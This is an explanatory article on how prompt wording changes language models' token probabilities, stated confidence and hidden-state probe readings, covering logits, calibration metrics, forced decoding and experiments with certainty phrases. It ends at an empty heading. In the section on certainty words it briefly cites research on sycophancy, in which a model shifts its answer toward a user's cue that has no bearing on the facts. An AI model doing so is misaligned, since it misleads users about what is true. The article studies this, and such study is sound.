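# How Prompt Wording Changes a Language Model's Probabilities and Stated Confidence, and Whether It Changes What the Model Internally Represents as True

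## What a model's probabilities, confidence reports and hidden states are

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes the probability that each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary comes next. Repeating this step produces whole answers. Researchers also use these probabilities to measure how sure the model is, or they ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Both measures depend on how the prompt words the question.

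Two prompts can ask who directed the film *Fight Club* in different ways. One gives only the question, followed by "Answer:". The other first asks for a best guess, as short as possible and with no explanation. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses both wordings to study how confidence should be measured. The longer prompt adds no information about who made the film, but the model will generally give "David Fincher" a different probability after each prompt, and a percentage it states for that answer may differ too. Forceful wording, praise, rudeness or a user's confident claim can also change these numbers. Such a change may reflect a change in what the model internally represents as true, or only in its output. To tell which, we need to know where each number comes from, because a change at one point in the computation need not mean a change at another.

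### From the prompt to hidden states

Software first splits the prompt into *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. An embedding layer then replaces each token with a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers. Roughly speaking, tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, as Keeling and Street (2024) explain in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*.

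The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this passage as a running sum. Each layer holds several attention heads and a feed-forward network. An attention head takes the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, weights them by relevance, and adds a mixture of their contents to the current vector. In this way the word "directed" can affect the vector at the question mark that follows it. The feed-forward network works on each position separately and also adds its result:

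$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention update} + \text{feed-forward update}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, called a *hidden state* or an activation. A prompt yields one hidden state for each token at each layer. The model that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines has 29 hidden states at each position, one from the embedding and 28 from the layers, and each contains 2,048 numbers.

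Attention at each position draws only on that position and earlier ones, so a phrase can affect only its own hidden states and those after it. If a user adds "I'm certain it was Tarantino" at the end of a question, the hidden states for the question itself do not change. The hidden state at the prompt's last position can reflect the whole prompt, and the model uses it to compute the first token of its answer, so researchers often take their readings there.

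### Logits and the softmax

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a large table of weights, the unembedding matrix. The result is one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits*, and they can be positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. Training typically uses $T = 1$, where the temperature has no effect.

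Suppose there are only two possible tokens, "Yes" with a logit of 2 and "No" with a logit of 1. Since $e^2$ is about 7.39 and $e^1$ is about 2.72, the probability of "Yes" is 7.39/10.11, or 73%, and the probability of "No" is 27%. If a change in the prompt's wording adds 1 to the logit of "No", the two logits are equal and each answer gets 50%. If it adds 1 to both logits instead, the probabilities stay at 73% and 27%, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

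The same change in a logit can also change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting logits. With logits of 6 and 1, "Yes" has a probability of 99.3%. Adding 1 to the logit for "No" lowers that to 98.2%, a fall of about one percentage point, compared with 23 in the earlier example. A small shift in a probability near 0% or 100% may therefore reflect as big a change in the logits as a much larger shift in a probability closer to 50%. Temperature also affects probabilities, without changing the logits. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 lowers the original 73% to 62%, so a fair comparison of two wordings uses the same $T$ for both.

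Most answers are more than one token long. The model produces a token, appends it to the text and runs again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. If "David" has probability 0.8 and "Fincher", given "David", has 0.9, the full name has 0.72. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so Kim and Kang use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is 0.85.

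For multiple-choice questions, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, apply the softmax only to the logits of the permitted answers. The resulting percentages are easy to compare, but they leave out any probability the model gave to other tokens.

### Token probability, reported confidence and probe readings

Researchers use the word "confidence" for at least three different measurements. *Token probability* is the probability that a model assigns to a particular next token, given the preceding text. It applies to a string of text and only indirectly to a fact. "Fincher", "David Fincher" and "The director was David Fincher" all give the same answer, but the probability of that answer is divided among them. A prompt that encourages full sentences can lower the probability of a bare "Fincher" without making any other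 director more likely. Keeling and Street list this as one obstacle to inferring a model's degree of belief from its output probabilities.

One way around the problem is to sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and measure how the probability spreads over the groups. *Semantic entropy*, the usual measure of that spread, is low when most of the probability falls on one meaning.

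*Reported confidence* is the certainty a model states about its own answer. Many researchers call it verbal or verbalized confidence, and *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a number or category that the model gives on request. Studies use different scales. Kim and Kang's main prompt asks for a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, and Zhang and colleagues ask for a score from 0 to 10. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) uses both a scale from 0 to 100 and a set of five labels from "certain" to "no idea".

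A confidence report is generated text, whatever its scale. After the word "Confidence:", the model computes logits for "80", "90" and the other numbers as it would for any token, so a reported "80%" has a probability of its own. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a method that works directly on the probabilities of these number tokens. Nothing in the architecture requires the reported number to equal the probability the model gave its answer, so a model can assign "Fincher" 73% and then write that it is 95% sure.

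A *probe reading* is a number that a small classifier, trained by a researcher, computes from the model's hidden states. It does not appear in the model's output. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey by Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), gives a reason for taking this reading: some information is lost between hidden states and token probabilities, and more is lost between tokens and meanings. Hidden states may therefore hold distinctions that the output does not show. Whether any of the three measurements amounts to a belief is a separate question.

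### Linear probes, truth directions and steering

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a hidden state. Its usual form is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in it, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. It is the softmax for two options with one logit fixed at zero, so a total of 1 again gives 73%. To train a probe for truth, a researcher runs many true and false statements through the model, stores the hidden states, fits $w$ and $b$ to the labels, and then tests the result on statements that played no part in the fitting. The model's own weights do not change.

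What a probe measures depends on the labels used to train it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), the label is whether the model's answer is correct. Ghosh and colleagues instead label each question by how much the model's sampled answers disagree. Disagreement is different from correctness because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Labels can also correlate with a property the researcher did not intend to measure. For example, true sentences are often likely ones too, so a probe trained on truth may partly measure how plausible the text is.

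The weights $w$ of a trained probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. If the labels were "true" and "false", that direction is called a *truth direction*, and hidden states of true statements tend to lie further along it than those of false ones. A researcher can also find a truth direction without training a classifier, by subtracting the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) applies much the same method to correct and incorrect answers. It computes the direction from fifty labelled examples, then scores any new hidden state by taking its dot product with that direction (multiplying matching entries and adding the results).

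Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation. The information may be present in the hidden state without any later layer making use of it. *Steering* is a way to test for use. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction $u$ to the hidden state,

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

and observes what happens to the output. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value pushes the opposite way. A related operation removes whatever part of the hidden state lies along $u$. If the answers change, the direction has a causal effect on them. That alone does not establish that the effect has to do with truth, since a push that makes the model say "Yes" more often would also change the answers.

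Probing and steering require access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and mainly from those with up to about 70 billion parameters. Outside researchers studying a closed commercial model can see only its text and sometimes a few token probabilities.

### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

*Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a calibrated system that makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, and gets 80 right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer given with 80% confidence can't be calibrated or miscalibrated by itself.

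The standard summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each. ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. Zero is a perfect score. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A score of 1 means every right answer ranks above every wrong one, and chance would give 0.5.

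Imagine ten questions, five easy and five hard. The model gets four of the easy ones and one of the hard ones right, and its answers stay the same throughout. Only the confidence it reports varies with the prompt:

| Prompt | Confidence on easy questions | Confidence on hard questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Forceful | 90% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Flattening | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

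Under the forceful prompt, the gaps are 10 points on the easy questions and 50 on the hard ones, which average to 0.30. AUROC stays the same because the order of the answers does not change. (Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs, of which 16 are in the right order, 8 are ties and 1 is in the wrong order. With each tie counting as half, the score is 20 out of 25.) The flattening prompt gives a perfect ECE, but its confidence reports are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues compare such reports to those of a forecaster who always predicts the historical average.

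Two kinds of confidence can agree with each other and still be badly calibrated. If token probability and reported confidence are both 95% on questions that the model gets right 60% of the time, they agree perfectly, but both are much too high. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the word "calibration" only for comparisons with correctness.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

A *base model* is trained only to predict text, mostly from the internet. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions. An *instruction-tuned model* is a base model that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. This extra training changes the model's probabilities, so *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tests only base models.

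The two kinds of model also need different prompts. Zhang and colleagues give a base model two worked examples to show it the required format, but they tell an instruction-tuned model what the format is. A difference between the two kinds of model may therefore come partly from their training and partly from the text before the question.

Some of that text is easy to overlook. Instruction-tuned models usually receive their input through a *chat template*, which wraps the user's words in special markers for the start and end of each turn. Some templates also add words of their own. The template for Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, adds a default opening instruction that gives the model's name and maker and describes it as a helpful assistant. Even when the user types only a question, the model receives this instruction before it.

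## How the text before an answer changes the probability of its tokens

Many kinds of text can precede an answer, including the default instruction in a chat template. To measure how this text affects the answer's probability, researchers keep the answer the same and change the text before it. If the model wrote a new answer each time, the wording might differ, and the researchers would be comparing the probabilities of different strings.

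In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues reordered four worked examples in a prompt for a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3. The model's accuracy at labelling film reviews as positive or negative ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% depending on the order. When they replaced the review with "N/A" in one of their prompts, the model still gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%.

### Scoring a fixed answer

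The usual method is *forced decoding*, also called teacher forcing. Software places a chosen answer after a chosen text and runs the model over both. At each position, the model computes probabilities for the next token. Instead of sampling a token, the software looks up the probability of the one that comes next in the chosen answer. One run covers the whole answer, which need not be one the model would have given.

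Many researchers call the geometric mean of these probabilities, which Kim and Kang use as their score, the *length-normalized likelihood*:

$$s(a \mid c) = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(a_t \mid c, a_{<t})\Bigr)^{1/N}$$

Here $c$ is the text before the answer, $a_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token, $a_{<t}$ denotes the answer tokens before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their product is 0.36, and the answer's score is the square root of that, 0.6. A four-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.4 also scores 0.6, although the product of its probabilities is 0.13.

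The score differs from the probability that the model will write the answer. If the first token has a probability of 0.1 and the second has a probability of 0.99 given the first, the model would write the answer about one time in ten, but the score is 0.31. The score also depends on which tokens count as the answer. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) scores only a short answer field, because four-fifths of the tokens in its outputs are formatting or belong to a longer explanation. It also computes the probabilities in a separate run. Software that forces an output into a required format blocks some tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so probabilities recorded while it runs would not be the model's own.

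### One answer after three texts

Kim and Kang use forced decoding to find out how much the preceding text matters. They test five instruction-tuned, open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Ministral-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. The questions come from four datasets covering trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and exam subjects (MMLU). Each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset has 734 to 1,155 questions.

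Each model answers every question once, with greedy decoding, after a prompt that requests a short guess and the probability that it is correct. Software marks the guess right if it matches a reference answer, or if one of the two contains the other. From then on the guess and its mark stay fixed, and Kim and Kang score the guess after three different texts:

| Text before the answer | Mean token score | AUROC | ECE |
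|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question: the user's turn has the question and "Answer:", and the model's turn starts with the answer | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Moved label: the user's turn has only the question, and the model's turn starts with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.549 | 0.297 |
| Original prompt: the user's turn has the request for a guess and a probability, and the model's turn starts with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

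The same answers to the same questions get an average score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that produced them. ECE hardly changes, but only because the errors go in opposite directions. The average score is below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. Which text gives better calibration therefore depends on how hard the questions are. The original prompt did better in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model got more than half the questions right, and in none where it got fewer than half right.

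AUROC shows a different kind of change because it depends only on the order of the scores. Applying any increasing function to the scores, such as doubling or squaring them, would not change it. A rise from 0.568, little better than chance, to 0.757 means that many right answers that had scored below wrong ones now score above them. AUROC rises in all 20 combinations, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase excludes zero in 17 of them.

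Recalibration gives the same result. Kim and Kang use isotonic regression, which finds the increasing function that best converts scores into chances of being right. They then compute the Brier score, the average squared gap between that chance and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. With a function fitted separately for each text, the Brier score is 0.196 after the bare question and 0.170 after the original prompt. Applying a function fitted on one text's scores to the other's raises the Brier score by 0.124 or 0.149, depending on the direction. The result is about 0.32 in both cases, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%.

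The choice of text can change which measure of confidence looks best. The probabilities that the models reported for these guesses have an average AUROC of 0.702, higher than that of the token score after the bare question but lower than that of the token score after the original prompt. Which measure does better changes with the text in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in 8 of those the confidence intervals exclude a tie under both texts.

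### The instruction matters more than the answer's position

The bare question and the original prompt differ in several ways, so Kim and Kang also change the parts separately. They combine four versions of the user's prompt with two labels at the start of the model's turn, and score the same answers in all eight cases:

| User's prompt | AUROC after "Answer:" | AUROC after "Guess:" | Mean score after "Answer:" | Mean score after "Guess:" |
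|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 0.229 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Original prompt without its request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.608 | 0.663 |
| Original prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 | 0.612 | 0.732 |

Most of the change comes from the instruction to give only a guess, as short as possible and not in a complete sentence. With "Answer:" as the label, this instruction raises AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 and triples the mean score. It raises AUROC for every model, by between 0.060 (Mistral-7B) and 0.225 (Qwen2.5-7B). Moving "Answer:" from the user's turn to the model's turn changes AUROC by only 0.019. Asking for a probability raises the mean score after "Guess:" from 0.663 to 0.732 but barely changes the ranking, so it makes the model look surer without making its scores more informative. The size of each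 effect depends on the order in which the parts are added to the prompt, and Kim and Kang do not assign each part a fixed share of the total change.

The instruction probably has this effect because a string's probability depends on both how likely the model is to give that answer in any wording and how likely it is to word the answer that way.

$$P(\text{string}) = P(\text{answer}) \times P(\text{string} \mid \text{answer})$$

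In an invented example, a model gives the right answer to question A 90% of the time and a particular wrong answer to question B 50% of the time, counting every wording of each answer. Both answers can be given in one word, but after a bare question the model usually writes a full sentence. It uses the single word in 10% of cases for A and 30% for B, perhaps because a full sentence is more natural for A. The single words then have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.15, so the wrong answer to B is more probable than the right answer to A. If an instruction to be brief raises the share of single-word answers to 80% for both questions, the probabilities become 0.72 and 0.40, and the right answer to A is more probable.

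In this example the ranking improves even though the model is no more or less likely to give either answer. The rise in AUROC rules out a mere rescaling of the scores, but it doesn't establish that the instruction changed the model's assessment of any question. Kim and Kang do not measure the two factors separately, so the explanation remains a conjecture. It fits well with another of their tests, in which the question lists options and the model replies with a letter. This format leaves little freedom of wording, and the plainer prompt already asks for the letter alone. The change in AUROC there averages only 0.043.

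Part of the jump to 0.732 occurs because greedy decoding chose these answers for having the most probable tokens after the original prompt. To estimate this advantage, Kim and Kang collect a second set of answers from the same models with a prompt that asks for a short guess but no probability. The two sets score nearly the same after the bare question, 0.149 and 0.157, but 0.732 and 0.545 after the original prompt, so the advantage is about 0.19. The second set still gains 0.39 from a prompt that did not produce it, although the two sets contain the same string for four questions in ten.

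Larger models show the effect too. AUROC rises by 0.20 to 0.30 on average in Qwen2.5 models with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters and a Ministral model with 14 billion. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or answers that follow reasoning.

Small changes in wording matter much less than changes in what the prompt requests. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, wrote ten versions of an instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They compared the likelihoods of answers with the same meaning across the ten versions, using 11 models from 7 to 123 billion parameters. The standard deviation across versions for each question averaged about 0.06 on SciQ and 0.05 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. The likelihoods may be so similar because all ten versions restrict the form of the answer in the same way, by requiring a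 short reply.

Probabilities can also shift a lot while a model's written answers stay equally good. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, multiple-choice science questions in 12 prompt formats. When they counted the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across formats. When the model wrote its answer and another model judged the meaning, accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. They conclude that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier reports came from the scoring method.

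### Base models and paraphrased questions

In the base versions of Kim and Kang's five models, the text before the answer has a smaller and less regular effect. The average change in AUROC falls from 0.189 to 0.137, and its direction is no longer consistent, since the original prompt gives the higher AUROC in only 9 of 20 combinations. The average change in ECE falls by about half, from 0.287 to 0.140.

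Some of this difference may come from the measurement. Base models often do not follow the requested format, and Kim and Kang have to discard those outputs. They keep 12% of the questions for Ministral, 16% for Llama and 37% for Mistral, against more than 90% for the two Qwen models. The remaining questions may not be typical. The Ministral, Llama and Mistral base models also have no chat template, so there is no boundary between the user's turn and the model's.

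Training may be another reason. On the internet, a short answer often follows "Question:" and "Answer:", so a base model may give one without any instruction, whereas an instruction-tuned model often replies in full sentences. An instruction to be brief would then have a larger effect on the tuned model. Kim and Kang's study does not isolate this cause, but other work also finds that tuning makes a model's probabilities depend more on wording.

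Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, reword the question itself. For example, they paraphrase "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" as "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" They sample several answers to each paraphrase and pool them. This doesn't require token probabilities, so it also works with closed models.

Their uncertainty measure starts by turning each answer into a vector, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The total variance of these vectors is the model's uncertainty about the question. It splits into two parts:

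$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{within}} + U_{\text{between}}$$

$U_{\text{within}}$ is the average spread among answers to the same paraphrase. $U_{\text{between}}$ is the spread of the average answers to different paraphrases. The *prompt sensitivity ratio* is $U_{\text{between}}/U_{\text{total}}$, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Even if the wording made no difference, the averages would vary by chance because each comes from only a few samples. Cox and colleagues put the ratio expected from chance alone at $1/n_s$, where $n_s$ is the number of answers per paraphrase, so it is 16.7% with six answers to each of two paraphrases.

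Cox and colleagues compare the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. With six answers to each of two paraphrases, the ratio on TriviaQA is 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the ratio is 25.5% for the base model and 32.1% for the chat model. The chat model has the higher ratio in every comparison, and they conclude that post-trained models are "particularly prompt-sensitive".

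The ratio alone only modestly supports that conclusion. The base model is also well above the chance level, and with six paraphrases and two answers to each, the two models differ by only about one percentage point. A higher ratio can also come from less variation among answers to the same wording, instead of more variation between wordings, and post-training tends to narrow a model's range of answers.

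Stronger evidence comes from AUROC, which measures how well the uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones. Cox and colleagues compare 12 answers from one wording with 12 answers spread over six wordings. On TriviaQA, using six wordings raises the chat model's AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836, while the base model's rises only from 0.875 to 0.881. On Natural Questions, the chat model's rises from 0.681 to 0.731 and the base model's from 0.778 to 0.779. One wording already captures most of the information about uncertainty available from the base model's answers, but not from the chat model's. GPT-3.5, another post-trained model, improves from 0.835 to 0.874 on TriviaQA with four wordings.

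These models are old, and the study tests only Llama 2 in both versions. However, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reaches a compatible result. It groups sampled answers by meaning and finds that the resulting confidence of base models closely matches their accuracy. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs, systematically breaks this match.

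### Dice, coins and known odds

For a factual question, nobody knows what probability a model ought to give its answer. For a die roll the correct value is one in six. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, use this to compare token probabilities with a known standard. They gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten prompts such as "Roll a six-sided die. Tell me what you get", each with a request to respond only with the result. A second version of each prompt added a cue about the odds, such as a "fair" die or a choice made "uniformly at random". They ran every prompt five times and averaged the probability of the result that the model gave:

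| Task | Correct probability | GPT-4.1, without and with cue | DeepSeek, without and with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.0, 0.999 | 1.0, 0.998 |
| Roll a die | 0.167 | 0.96, 0.924 | 0.3, 0.593 |
| Pick a playing card | 0.019 | 0.4, 0.13 | 0.6, 0.994 |
| Pick a Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.66, 0.2 | 0.979, 0.4 |

Every result was possible, but the probabilities did not match the odds. Both models rolled a 4 and flipped heads every time. The cues usually moved GPT-4.1's probabilities closer to the correct values, though those for the coin and the die stayed far off. In four of the ten tasks, the cues raised DeepSeek's probability for the chosen result when they should have lowered it. DeepSeek's value of 0.3 for the plain die roll may be unreliable, because a token with that probability would come up five times in a row only about once in 400 attempts.

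In conversation, both models could give the correct odds. So GPT-4.1 can state that each face of a die has a one-in-six chance and still put more than 90% on the token "4". *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported a similar mismatch when the prompt contained the numbers needed to work out the odds. In that study, the models' probabilities also depended on which words named the options, how common those words were and their order.

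Post-training moves a model's probabilities further from the correct odds. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) follows OLMo-2, an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training. The share of probability that would have to move to match the correct odds is 0.236 for the base model and grows at every later stage, reaching 0.442 at the end. Base models are not reliable either, but they tend to spread their probability more widely. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), where models choose a number from 30 options, one base model's most likely choice is 17, with a probability of 0.178. Its instruction-tuned version gives 0.993 to 15 and almost nothing to 17.

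### Reading a token probability as a degree of belief

A token probability measures how likely a model is to write a string of text, not how likely the text is to be true. GPT-4.1 therefore does not contradict itself about the die, because 0.924 is the probability that it writes "4" when told to report a roll, while one in six is the probability that a roll gives 4. Similarly, the score of 0.149 after a bare question does not mean that the models thought their answers had a 15% chance of being right, since the same answers from the same models scored 0.732 after another prompt in the same experiment. Kim and Kang conclude that no choice of text before the answer provides a neutral baseline.

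A model should become more certain of its answer when the prompt contains relevant facts, so not every change with the prompt is a fault. *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2024) finds that answers vary less as the prompt becomes more informative. An instruction to be brief also adds information, but only about the form of the answer.

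When the prompt stays the same, token probabilities can still help sort answers by how likely they are to be correct. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tested open models of up to about 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks. Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable outputs were usually also more often correct, at least for post-trained models. Among several responses to the same question, there was no consistent relationship between probability and correctness. This weakens the case for reading the probabilities as degrees of belief, which should above all rank the rival answers to a single question. However, many of these responses were long solutions, whose probability depends on the wording of every step.

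Comparing the probabilities of rival answers therefore helps show whether a prompt has changed a model's view of a fact. If "Fincher" rises from 0.15 to 0.73 and "Tarantino" rises in the same proportion, the prompt has probably made short answers more likely without changing the odds between the two directors. If "Fincher" rises while "Tarantino" falls across several wordings of the question, a change in the model's answer is the better explanation. The same comparison is useful for certainty markers such as "I'm sure", which may favour one answer or only change the kind of sentence that follows.

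## How certainty words and cited sources change answers

People often use phrases such as "I'm sure" or "according to Wikipedia" to show how sure they are of a claim or where they got it. A model should take into account the phrases that are good evidence, but it shouldn't change its answer because of those that have no bearing on the facts. Judging the experiments requires a way to tell the two kinds apart.

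### When a cue should change an answer

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move a degree of belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Suppose a model gives Paris a 99% chance of being the capital of France and London 1%, so the prior odds are 99 to 1 for Paris. A source then claims that the capital is London. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the source claiming this if London were the capital, divided by the probability if Paris were. If the ratio is 20, the odds for Paris fall to 99 to 20, or about 83%. The model should still answer "Paris", but with less confidence. If it had started at 60% for Paris and 40% for London, the same source should have lowered Paris to about 7% and changed the answer to "London".

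A cue has no evidential value if it is equally likely whichever answer is true. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so it should not change the model's probabilities. The value of a certainty word depends on who uses it. If people answering two-option questions are right 95% of the time when they say "I'm sure" and 70% of the time when they say "I think", their claims have likelihood ratios of 19 and 2.3. If someone says "I'm sure" about everything, the phrase adds no evidence.

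In real conversations, the model's prior odds and the likelihood ratio are usually both unknown. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) therefore use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging a change of answer, without assuming that models follow it.

### Fifty markers before the model's own answer

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (*Navigating the Grey Area*, 2023) began this line of research by adding 50 phrases to trivia questions. For example, a prompt might ask for the capital of France and continue with "I think it's", leaving the model to finish the sentence. The questions included 200 each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and *Jeopardy!*, plus 53 about capital cities. All had one-word answers, and a response counted as correct if the answer appeared in its first ten tokens.

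The phrases included *boosters*, which express high certainty ("Undoubtedly it's"), and *hedges*, which express low certainty ("Maybe it's"). Some contained *factive verbs* such as "know" and "realize", which presuppose that whatever follows is true. Others contained *evidential markers*, which indicate where the information comes from ("Wikipedia says it's"). Zhou and colleagues tested six OpenAI models, from the small GPT-3 Ada to GPT-4, and report these average accuracies:

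| Model | Boosters | Hedges | Factive verbs | Other phrases | Evidential markers | Other phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 9.1% | 7.9% | 7.8% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% | 23.7% | 27.6% | 28.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 31.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% | 33.6% | 34.7% | 30.1% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 39.2% | 46.8% | 34.7% | 46.8% | 44.9% | 43.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9% | 64.2% | 55.5% | 64.1% | 64.0% | 60.1% |
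| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% | 77.1% | 82.1% | 82.0% | 79.9% |

Most of the detailed results are for Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model. On the capital cities questions, it scored 14% after "We realize it's" and 100% after many other phrases. Across the four datasets, its accuracy averaged 40% after phrases expressing high certainty and 47% after phrases expressing low certainty. Factive verbs caused most of this gap. The differences are smaller for GPT-4, but boosters and factive verbs still do worse than the alternatives, and evidential markers do better.

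Most phrases lowered Davinci's accuracy compared with a plain question. On TriviaQA, it got 62.5% of the questions right with no added phrase, and only "Online says it's" raised that, to 66%. On the *Jeopardy!* questions, no phrase beat the plain format. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all six models and four datasets, six phrases did significantly better than the plain question. The six phrases with the highest accuracy all cite Wikipedia or the internet.

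Davinci named every capital city correctly after a plain question, so adding "We realize it's" probably did not make it lose that knowledge. The phrase may have made other continuations more natural, such as "We realize it's a difficult time". An instruction to be brief may affect token probabilities in a similar way. The experiment does not show whether the phrase also changed which answer the model favoured.

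The position of the phrase also mattered. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 fifty worked examples that taught it to add markers of certainty or uncertainty to its own answers. Accuracy was 63% when the marker came before the answer, 80% when it came after and 78% with no markers. Among markers placed before the answer, accuracy was higher with certainty (67%) than with uncertainty (59%). The model chose when to add a marker, so these figures are not directly comparable with those for fixed phrases, but they suggest that how much certainty lowers accuracy depends on the set-up.

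### Answer probabilities and training text

Hedges may raise accuracy, but among the questions that Davinci answered correctly, the probability of the right answer was slightly lower after low-certainty phrases than after high-certainty ones: 53% against 55% on TriviaQA, 47% against 51% on *Jeopardy!* and 42% against 45% on Natural Questions. Low-certainty phrases also spread the remaining probability more evenly. On TriviaQA, the entropy of the alternatives to the top token, a measure of this spread, was 2.98 after low-certainty phrases and 2.92 after high-certainty ones.

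Zhou and colleagues conclude that the gain in accuracy does not come from greater confidence in the answer. But the average probability of correct answers could fall even if the phrases had no effect on the probability of any single answer. Davinci got more questions right after the low-certainty phrases, and it may have been less sure of the extra ones, which would lower the average.

Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. In its section from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, expressions of uncertainty are more common in answers (436 per million words) than in questions (222). Expressions of certainty are more common in questions (280) than in answers (104). A person asking for help may write "I'm sure it's a simple error", while someone who knows the solution may politely begin with "I think".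 A model that imitates such text could therefore give worse answers after an expression of certainty.

The counts support only half of this explanation. "I know" makes up 245 of the 280 expressions of certainty per million words in questions, and 69 of the 104 in answers. Without "I know", the rates are almost the same, at about 34 in questions and 35 in answers. "It must be" is more common in answers. The pattern for uncertainty is more robust, because expressions other than "I think" are also about twice as common in answers.

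### The effect of "100% sure"

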